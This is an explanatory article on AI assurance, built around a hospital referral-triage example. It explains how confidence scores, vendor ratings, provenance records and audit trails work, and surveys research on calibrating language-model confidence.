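# Methods of AI assurance: confidence scores, vendor ratings, provenance records and audit trails

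## What AI assurance tries to show

AI assurance supplies evidence and argument that let people rely on a claim about an AI system without taking the maker's word for it. The term comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the measurements against agreed benchmarks, and communicating the result to the people who must decide whether the system deserves trust. These include buyers, regulators, insurers and the staff who use the system every day. They often receive the evidence in one of four forms: a confidence score attached to an output, a rating of the vendor, a provenance record of where something came from, or an audit trail of what happened.

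*AI assessments*, a policy paper by two accountancy bodies and the accounting firm EY, which sells such assessments, notes that policy texts sometimes use "assurance", "audit" and "certification" interchangeably. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) treat an audit as one large part of assurance. They say an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance also examines the process behind those outcomes and continues through the system's whole life. An audit trail is a record of events, which exists whether or not an auditor reads it.

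### Claims, evidence and who supplies them

*Systems and software engineering* (2025), a shared vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. A claim must be a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of a defined property and on the uncertainty around that value, and it must hold under stated conditions for a stated time. "The system is accurate" therefore does not qualify. A hospital buying software to sort its incoming letters might ask the vendor for a claim about typed letters from family doctors to the rheumatology clinic. The vendor could state with 95% confidence that, during 2027, the system will mark as routine at most one in a hundred of the letters that a specialist would mark urgent. This claim would not cover handwritten letters or letters that arrive in 2028.

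Evidence is the data that supports the claim, such as test or inspection results. An argument connects the evidence to the claim, and it nearly always relies on assumptions. Suppose the vendor tested the system on 2,000 old letters and it met the target. Applying that result to next year's letters assumes that they will be similar to the old ones. If half of the new letters turn out to be scans of handwriting, the test result is still true but gives little support for the claim. In the standard's terms, the vendor's argument can be valid, meaning that the conclusion would follow if the premises were true, but unsound because one premise is false.

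ISO/IEC/IEEE exclude services in continuous operation from the scope of their vocabulary, even though many AI products are such services. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of an assessment, because developers keep adjusting the models and the software around them. They want each audit finding to include the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

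Who supplies the evidence also matters. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) distinguishes three parties. The first party is the person or organisation that provides the thing being assessed, which for an AI product means the maker or seller. The second party has a user's interest in it, as a buyer does. The third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant who tests a product on the maker's behalf and under its direction is still doing first-party work, because the maker controls the assessment. Regulators who enforce consumer protection law count as second parties because they represent users.

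For the hospital, the accuracy figure in the vendor's brochure is first-party evidence. If the hospital's own staff run a thousand past letters through the system and compare the results with what specialists decided at the time, that is second-party evidence. A report from an independent testing laboratory would be third-party evidence. The usual argument for third-party evidence is that it avoids the conflict of interest in companies "grading their own homework", as Brundage and colleagues put it. But outsiders may not get to see the data and records they need, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide, and at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Readers can't tell from the label "third-party" alone how much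 the auditor could see. Unlike the vendor and the laboratory, the hospital has its own letters and knows what happened to the patients.

### A letter marked routine

In most hospitals, clinicians triage referral letters by hand. A general practitioner (GP) writes to a specialist clinic about a patient, and someone at the clinic reads the letter and decides how long the patient can wait. According to NHS England's *Using intelligent automation to improve the triage and referral management pathway*, the gastroenterology service at NHS Lothian in Scotland, for example, receives 16,000 new referrals a year, and a specialist has to read every one. Foley, Hession and colleagues (2026) note in *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage* that the letters also vary a good deal in quality, structure and completeness.

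Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read each letter to the rheumatology clinic and mark it urgent or routine. (Real schemes often have more categories. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) used five, with maximum safe waits from one day to twelve months.) One morning a letter arrives about a 71-year-old woman with new headaches, pain when she chews and blurred vision. A rheumatologist would suspect giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can destroy a patient's sight, and would want to see her at once. The system marks the letter routine. This error, called under-triage, exposes her to a delay that may harm her. It is more dangerous than over-triage, which takes up an early appointment that someone else may have needed more.

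The system has several parts, any of which could be at fault. The central part is a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A developer set the numbers by training the model on examples. More ordinary software scans the paper, extracts the text, adds the hospital's written instructions and puts the patient in a queue. People are also part of the system, and they may or may not look at the label before acting on it.

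### Four questions and four instruments

*Mind the Gap*, a paper from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, describes assurance as measuring the quality, reliability and trustworthiness of AI products, services, organisations or professionals. Someone with a single labelled letter also has narrower questions about that letter and its label.

| Question | Instrument | What it describes |
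|---|---|---|
| Is this output likely to be right? | Confidence score | One output |
| Is this supplier generally good? | Vendor rating | A company, or a product as a whole |
| Where did this item come from? | Provenance record | One item and its history |
| What happened, and who or what caused it? | Audit trail | A series of events |

A confidence score is a number attached to one output to indicate how likely it is to be correct. Suppose the system had returned "routine, 91%". Such figures are often based on token probabilities. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If "routine" receives 0.91 and "urgent" 0.08, the software will usually write "routine". The 0.91 is the model's probability for that word as a continuation of the text, not the share of such letters that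 really are routine. Only a test can show whether the score is calibrated, meaning that the two figures agree.

Of the four instruments, only the confidence score could have given the hospital a warning about this letter before anyone acted on the label. A cautious clinic would have passed the letter to a person at a score of 55%, but probably not at 91%. The one bad outcome doesn't show that the score was faulty, because even with perfect calibration, nine in a hundred labels scored at 91% would be wrong.

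A vendor rating is a grade, index score or benchmark rank for a supplier or its product as a whole. It could have helped the hospital choose between suppliers, and it might now affect how surprised the managers are, but it contains no information about the letter. The rating will very likely be the same the day after the error as it was the day before, and a product with a high average over many customers and tasks can still do poorly on rheumatology letters. A compliance certificate, an auditor's statement that an organisation's controls or management system meet a standard, has the same limitation.

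A provenance record covers where an item came from, what made it and what anyone has done to it since. For the letter, the hospital wants to know which practice sent it and whether the model received the text as the GP wrote it. The scanner may have dropped the second page, for example, which mentioned the patient's eyesight. For the label, the hospital wants to know which version of the model produced it and under what instructions.

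Two tools from cryptography make such records harder to fake. One is the hash, a short code computed from data. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. The hash standard from NIST, the US standards agency, states that any change to a message will almost certainly change its hash, and that finding two messages with the same hash is computationally infeasible. If the GP's computer recorded a hash of the electronic letter when it left, the hospital can compute the hash of the file it holds and compare the two. If they differ, the file has changed, though the comparison doesn't show how or why. If they match, the file is the same as when it left the GP's computer, but the fault could still lie in what the GP wrote or in what the hospital's system did with the file.

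The other tool is the digital signature. The signer has a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Signing software computes a hash of the data and combines it with the private key to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits both the key and the data. Under NIST's definition, a properly implemented digital signature verifies where the data came from and that it hasn't been altered, and bars the signer from later denying the signature. It doesn't show that the contents are true, since a GP can sign a letter that omits the blurred vision and a vendor's software can sign a wrong label.

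An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and of who or what caused them, kept so that other people can reconstruct what happened. For this letter it might show that the file arrived at 09:14, that the system marked it routine at 09:15, and that a booking clerk accepted the label at 11:40 without opening the letter. The same entry can also serve in the provenance record, but that record covers one item, even when the item moves between organisations, while an audit trail covers everything that happens in one system. The hospital also needs to know that nobody has edited the trail since. A single stored hash is weak protection if the person who alters an entry can replace the hash too, so some logs use hash chains, where each entry's hash depends on the one before.

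The audit trail has more to cover if the system is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. The system in the example only writes a label, and a clerk does the rest. If it also booked the appointment, wrote to the patient and closed the referral, no clerk would be involved at 11:40, and the log would be the main way to find out what the system had done.

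### Visible errors and attributable errors

ISO/IEC/IEEE define an error as a discrepancy between a computed or observed value and the true or correct one, so noticing an error requires both values. The hospital has the computed value as soon as the system writes "routine". The correct value has to come from a specialist who rereads the letter, a GP who rings to ask why nobody has called the patient in, or, in the worst case, the patient's loss of sight. An error is visible when someone has both values and can see that they differ, and attributable when someone can trace it to the person, organisation, model version or component that caused it.

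The correct value is often a matter of judgement, so people can identify some errors only if they already agree on what the answer should have been. To get a standard for comparison, Roberts had four rheumatologists sort twenty specially written letters independently and then agree on a consensus. For eight of the letters, they accepted either of two neighbouring categories.

It can be clear that an error occurred but not what caused it. Suppose the patient loses her sight and the hospital finds the word "routine" on her file. By then the vendor has replaced the model, nobody has kept the text the scanner produced, and the booking screen lets any clerk change a label without recording the change. The hospital knows that something went wrong but cannot tell whether the cause was the scanner, the model, the instructions or a clerk, so it cannot tell which other patients are at risk.

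The reverse also happens, and it is easier to overlook. The hospital might keep an excellent log, with every step signed and every model version noted, but have nobody who rereads routine letters. The entry for the wrong label then looks just like the thousands of entries for right ones. Better logging would not help, because the second value is missing. A confidence score can help a little, because a low one gives somebody a reason to reread the letter.

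Even a complete record may not show what caused an error. If the log shows that a particular model version wrote "routine" after receiving a letter without its second page, an investigator can test whether the missing page mattered by giving the same version the full letter, but only if the hospital or the vendor has kept the version, the instructions and the text. One rerun may not be enough, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. Roberts put each letter to each model three times to test for this. If a person may have caused the error, a signature can help identify them. In NIST's account of non-repudiation, an outsider can verify that data came from whoever possesses a particular private key. But if three clerks share one login, and the key belongs to the login, the signature can't show which of them was responsible.

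## How an AI system produces a confidence score

The hospital's system marked the letter "routine, 91%". Software can produce a figure like that by several methods, which use different data and measure different things. A buyer who sees only the percentage can't tell which method the vendor used.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's probability for each token | Almost none | How likely the model was to write those exact words |
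| Stated percentage | Text only | A few more tokens | Which number the model writes on request |
| Agreement between samples | Text only, in the simplest version | Several more answers, often ten, and the work of comparing them | How much the answer changes from run to run |
| Probe | The model's internal activations, and past answers with marks for right or wrong | Almost none after training | How far the model's internal state resembles its state on past questions it got right |
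| Second model | Past answers with marks for right or wrong | One run of another model | How far the question and answer resemble past ones that were right |

### Token probabilities

If the answer is a single word, such as "routine", the software uses that word's probability as the score. For a longer answer, it multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, treated here as whole words. Suppose the hospital asks which disease the letter suggests, and the model writes "giant cell arteritis". The model gave "giant" a probability of 0.60, "cell" 0.99 after "giant", and "arteritis" 0.98 after "giant cell". The score is 0.60 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.58.

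The score of 0.58 for "giant cell arteritis" is too low as a measure of confidence in the diagnosis, because the disease is also called "temporal arteritis". If "temporal" had a probability of 0.30 as the first word and "arteritis" had 0.97 after it, "temporal arteritis" would score 0.29, and the two names together would have a probability of 0.87. Extra words also lower the score, even when the diagnosis is the same. If the model had written "The letter suggests giant cell arteritis", with probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the first three words, the score would have been 0.29.

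A common correction for length is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. The short answer then scores 0.83 and the long one 0.82. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this correction has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification. The corrected score is also no longer the probability of the answer.

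When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning usually already contains the conclusion, so the answer's tokens get high probabilities whether or not the reasoning was sound. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this in a small model they had trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. The answer's token probability was on average 36 percentage points away from the model's accuracy. Yet it separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other score they tried, with an AUROC of 0.72. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A hospital could use such a score to decide which letters to reread first, but shouldn't show it to clerks as a percentage.

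### Stated percentages

The software can also ask the model to write down its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which works with any chat product. The model generates this number by predicting what comes next, as it does with every other word, and the numbers are mostly high. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collected ten responses per maths question from each of three models, and fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 50%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of them and got 57% right. The AUROC was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

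Relying on hedges that the model adds unprompted works no better. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably". Answers with a hedge were wrong 64% of the time, but those without one were still wrong 40% of the time, so the lack of a hedge is little reassurance.

P(True), a hybrid method, prompts the model to classify a given answer as true or false and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. Like the first method, it requires access to token probabilities.

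### Agreement between samples

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model may classify the same letter differently on different runs. If nine runs out of ten give "routine", the software can report 90% confidence. With free-text answers, the software must first group the answers by meaning, because ten differently worded sentences may all name the same disease.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed, measures how widely the meanings of the answers are spread. The model first answers the question several times, ten in their main tests. Another language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so "giant cell arteritis" and "temporal arteritis" should end up together. Finally the software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes:

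SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) log P(c|x)

Here x is the question, c is a group of answers with the same meaning, P(c|x) is that group's share of the total probability, and the sum runs over all the groups. If the vendor doesn't reveal token probabilities, the software can use each group's share of the ten answers instead. Suppose seven answers name giant cell arteritis, two migraine and one sinusitis. The entropy is then −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

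Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets with six models from 2023. It had an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. It sometimes grouped answers incorrectly. For a question about when a television service was launched, it treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers.

A more serious limit is that comparing runs can reveal only errors that vary between them. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained the mistake. In the hospital, if the scanner drops the second page of the letter, all ten runs will use the same incomplete text and may well all return "routine".

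Cacioli reports a far higher AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples, but calculated it from the number of correct samples. Counting those requires an answer key, which nobody has for a new letter.

### Probes and second models

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which determine its output. A probe is a small formula, often a weighted sum, that uses the activations to predict whether the model's answer will be right. To train a probe, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers, marks each response right or wrong, and adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the marks. A second model can learn to make the same prediction from the text of the questions and answers alone.

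Cacioli's main probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the trivia questions where Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. But probes depend heavily on the cases in their training data. When Damani and colleagues trained a probe on HotpotQA, the average gap between its confidence and the model's accuracy was 10 percentage points on that set and 38 on six others. For a full-sized second model, the gap rose from 7 points to 24. A probe that a vendor trained on typed rheumatology letters might therefore be badly wrong about handwritten ones, and retraining it would require a new batch of specialists' decisions.

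### Why stated confidence departs from internal signals

The probe results show that activations can contain information about correctness that is missing from the stated number. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the reason in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). They used four question sets covering mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. With separate prompts, they asked each model for an answer and for its confidence that it could answer correctly. They ran each question 50 times to measure how often the model got it right, then trained one probe to predict that accuracy and another to predict the stated confidence. In Qwen2.5, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% in stated confidence.

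A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and its prediction rises as the activations move in that direction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity of the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the model, so the activations can move a long way in the direction that predicts accuracy with almost no effect on the predicted confidence.

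Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal, so a low cosine is weak evidence of more separation than chance would produce. It mainly shows that the expected link is missing. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found an average angle of 76 to 80 degrees between the sets, about the same as the 79 degrees for random sets.

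The directions were less aligned when one prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. A different method of finding the directions gave a cosine as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it had to do both. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", although their joint prompt asked for the rating first, before the model had written any reasoning.

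They argue that the model has the information but fails to use it when it writes the number. To test this, they pushed the activations along the confidence direction far enough that the stated number should match the accuracy probe's estimate for each question. On the mathematics questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 15 percentage points to 4 in Llama, from 35 to 3 in Mistral and from 36 to 11 in Qwen2.5. This is good evidence for their view in small models answering questions with checkable answers. The method isn't yet practical for a product, because each score was an average of 50 generated ratings.

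A model's confidence score also depends on where the answer appears in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They placed the same answer either in the model's earlier turn or in the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Average confidence was higher for the model's "own" answers by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was also more confident in its "own" answers, by 8, 11 and 22 points respectively.

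The researchers supplied all four options in turn, so the model had not chosen most of its "own" answers. The effect must therefore come largely from where the answer appears. A vendor can reduce it with little effort by sending the letter and the label back in a new message, as if a clerk had written the label. The model would still be overconfident. Only one of the four options can be right, so its confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was 198% to 315% for the model's "own" answers and 135% to 243% for the user's.

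### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame part of the problem on how developers grade their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score if it guesses. With a 10% chance, for example, it can expect 0.1 points from a guess and none from "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

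"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in a test's instructions and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right should abstain, because its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1. At 95%, the expected score is 0.5, so the model should answer.

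The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much overconfidence comes from benchmarks. There is better evidence that something in the later stages of training widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. A base model has learned only to predict text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six models on MMLU and found that the average gap between token probabilities and accuracy was 16 percentage points larger in the chat versions than in the base versions, even though the chat versions were more accurate. But this further training usually includes learning which answers people prefer, so the overconfidence may come from people preferring answers that sound sure rather than from benchmarks.

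### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the training reward so that the model receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and its stated confidence (the Brier score). A right answer at 90% confidence receives 1 − 0.01, or 0.99. A wrong answer receives −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1−p), which equals p². The model therefore gains most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. An obviously wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

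On the HotpotQA question set, this method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 3 percentage points, from 37 with training that rewarded only correctness. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62% with this method and 63% with the other. On six other question sets the gap fell from 46 points to 21, which is still too large for anyone to take the percentages literally.

Wang and colleagues found one reason such training falls short. A reward can only affect numbers the model writes, so a model that rarely writes "30%" has little chance to learn when 30% would have earned a higher reward. After they trained a model with Damani and colleagues' reward, its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. They therefore added an earlier stage that trains the model on examples with confidence levels spread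 evenly across the scale. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 14 percentage points to 9 on eight mathematics benchmarks, and from 31 to 18 on eight others.

Cacioli ran into a similar problem while training Gemma to state how often it would answer a question correctly. The first attempt used only questions where the model's most frequent answer was right. Nearly all the training examples then had high confidence, and the AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. A second attempt, which was not in the original plan, included questions the model got wrong, and the AUROC rose to 0.77. But the model now wrote either 5% or 95% almost every time, and its accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 57% to 50%. The model was right on 77% of the answers it marked 95%.

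## Testing whether confidence scores match results

To find out what "91%" is worth, the hospital needs past letters for which specialists have already decided the right category. It can then check how often the system's labels were right at each level of confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(correct | score = p) = p

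for every p from 0 to 1.

### Calibration error, the Brier score and discrimination

Few outputs have exactly the same score, so testers sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct outputs. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here n is the total number of outputs, nₖ is the number in bin k, aₖ is the share of those that are correct and cₖ is their average score.

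The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a system scores ten labels at 0.6 and gets them all right, then scores another ten at 1.0 and gets six right. If one wide bin holds all twenty, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.8, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.4.

The Brier score avoids bins. It averages the squared gap between score and outcome that Damani and colleagues used as a penalty in training:

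Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the score of output i, and yᵢ is 1 if that output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A lower result is better.

Suppose the hospital's system labels ten letters, scores each label at 0.9 and gets seven right. Each right label contributes (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each wrong one contributes 0.9², or 0.81. The Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10, which is 0.25. If the vendor changes all ten scores to 0.7, the Brier score becomes (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10, or 0.21, and the ECE falls from 0.2 to 0. The scores are now perfectly calibrated on these letters, but because they are all the same, a clerk still can't use them to tell which three labels are wrong.

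That requires discrimination, which the AUROC measures. The AUROC is 0.5 for both sets of scores because ties count as half. A better system might score five of the right labels at 1.0 and the other five labels, two of them right, at 0.4. Its scores would be just as well calibrated, and a clerk with time to reread five letters could choose the five scored at 0.4 and find all three errors.

| Scores for ten labels, seven of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
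|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 for five (all right), 0.4 for five (two right) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The Brier score combines both properties. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) splits it into reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability here is an error, the average squared gap between score and accuracy. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each score differs from overall accuracy. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, so it is 0.21 for all three systems in the table. The first system has a reliability error of 0.04 and no resolution, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The third has no reliability error and a resolution of 0.09, which gives 0.12. The same paper compared probes with stated percentages as ways of scoring answers from two reasoning models. The probes had almost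 no reliability error, while the models' stated percentages had a large one and lower resolution.

Ten letters are far too few to test calibration. Even if a score of 0.9 were perfectly calibrated, there would be about a 7% chance that seven or fewer of the ten labels were right. With 100 letters scored at 91%, the margin of error is still about six percentage points either way.

### ConfidenceBench

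*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tests the confidence percentages that 15 models give for their own answers. The test, ConfidenceBench, has 200 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers keep private so that developers can't train on them. Some are spatial puzzles or precise calculations. Others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model can't know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered every question three times.

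Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% can expect a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, and four other models also did worse than the guesser.

This baseline is easy to misread because the guesser is wrong three times out of four, and outcomes that lopsided are easy to forecast. The outcomes of a model that is right two-thirds of the time are harder to forecast. A fairer baseline is the score the same model would have got by stating its overall accuracy, a, on every question, which is a(1 − a).

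| | Correct | Brier score | Brier score if always stating overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 was one of five models that did worse than the guesser, but its percentages contained some useful information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better by writing "55%" every time.

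The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. It can't show how people in general compare with models. The gap of 0.002 between the volunteer and the best models is also smaller than those models' variation between runs. Refusals affect the scores too, because ffrench-Constant and colleagues count each one as a random answer at 25%. GPT-5 Nano refused 19% of the time. Across the models, most refusals were on the questions about words in books, largely on copyright grounds, so GPT-5 Nano's score of 0.133 partly reflects a policy on quotation.

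### Later tests and harder questions

Developers have since released stronger models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues plan a public leaderboard for them, but the later results here come from other tests. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about a synthetic set of financial documents, three times each. Working from a folder with only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence on all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it got 83% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence on 97 answers. Its confidence on those averaged 94.5%, and it got 95% of them right. It was less reliable when it stated 80% to 89% confidence, getting 13 of 20 answers right.

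When Sánchez then added irrelevant documents to the folder, Fable 5's accuracy on its most confident answers fell to 89%, while its average confidence on them barely changed. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from marking errors, because the automatic grader rejected correct answers whose dates or sums of money were written differently from the answer key.

A model can also be badly calibrated and still discriminate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give its estimate for each. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The estimates averaged 62%, but the model solved nine problems, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25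 it would have got by stating 50% every time. Yet its AUROC was 0.71, and it solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could use these scores to choose which problem to try first, though with only nine successes the AUROC is a rough estimate.

On some tasks, confidence scores don't even rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a narrow task about the ages of authors. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed a good deal between models, so a score was mostly an indication of which model had answered.

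Much of the variation between tests comes from how hard the questions are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easy science questions. To vary the difficulty alone, the researchers asked each model to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to give the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They compared these answers with the true chances from life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average stated confidence was 34%, but the true chance was about 10%.

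Question writers can therefore produce almost any calibration error by choosing the questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. At launch, models got fewer than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80%. In the hospital, a score that is accurate for typical letters could be far too high for difficult ones, and the overall ECE would not show this if most letters were easy.

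One kind of test can be run without knowing the correct answers. If one statement follows from another, it can't be less probable than the other. For example, the chance that a patient has some form of arteritis must be at least as high as the chance of giant cell arteritis. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time, even when their scores looked well calibrated. A hospital could run such checks on new letters before a specialist has seen them, but passing the checks wouldn't show that the scores were right.

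### Temperature scaling

A vendor whose scores are too high can often correct them without retraining the model. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a number called a logit for each possible label. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number T before the software converts them into probabilities:

score = max softmax(z/T)

Here z is the list of logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With two labels and T = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, so 99% becomes 91%, 91% becomes 76% and 60% becomes 55%. The vendor chooses the T that maximizes the sum of the log probabilities of the correct labels over a set of past cases.

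Temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy, because the label with the largest logit before scaling still has the largest logit afterwards. Guo and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers. On a 100-category image dataset, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with thousands of parameters fitted the calibration cases too closely and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

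With two labels, temperature scaling can't improve discrimination either, because it doesn't change how the outputs are ranked. With more labels, the ranking may shift slightly. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) applied the method to two small models answering medical exam questions. A single T removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. For the Jais model on Arabic questions, the ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.04. But Jais got only 31% of those questions right, and after scaling nearly all its scores were close to that figure. The AUROC was 0.58, so the result is close to the example of the ten labels restated at 0.7. Qwen2.5's scores on the English questions were more useful. Its error rate was 44% overall but 10% on the fifth of the questions where its scores most clearly favoured one option.

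If a product reports only a stated percentage, with no logits to divide, the vendor can instead use histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy observed in that score's range. Each of GPT-5.6-sol's 123 answers in the top range would then get a score of 83%.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of one label with a score, the software can report a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction does this for any model. Suppose the clinic has three categories, urgent, soon and routine, and will accept a 10% error rate. In the version that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present first, the steps are:

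1. Collect 99 past letters that played no part in training the model, each with a specialist's label.
2. For each letter, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the specialist's label. The result is large when the model thought the right label unlikely.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. In general, with n cases and an error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
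4. For a new letter, report every label whose probability is at least 1 minus that number.

If the 90th smallest result is 0.85, the software reports every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A letter with probabilities of 0.70 for routine, 0.20 for soon and 0.10 for urgent would get "routine or soon".

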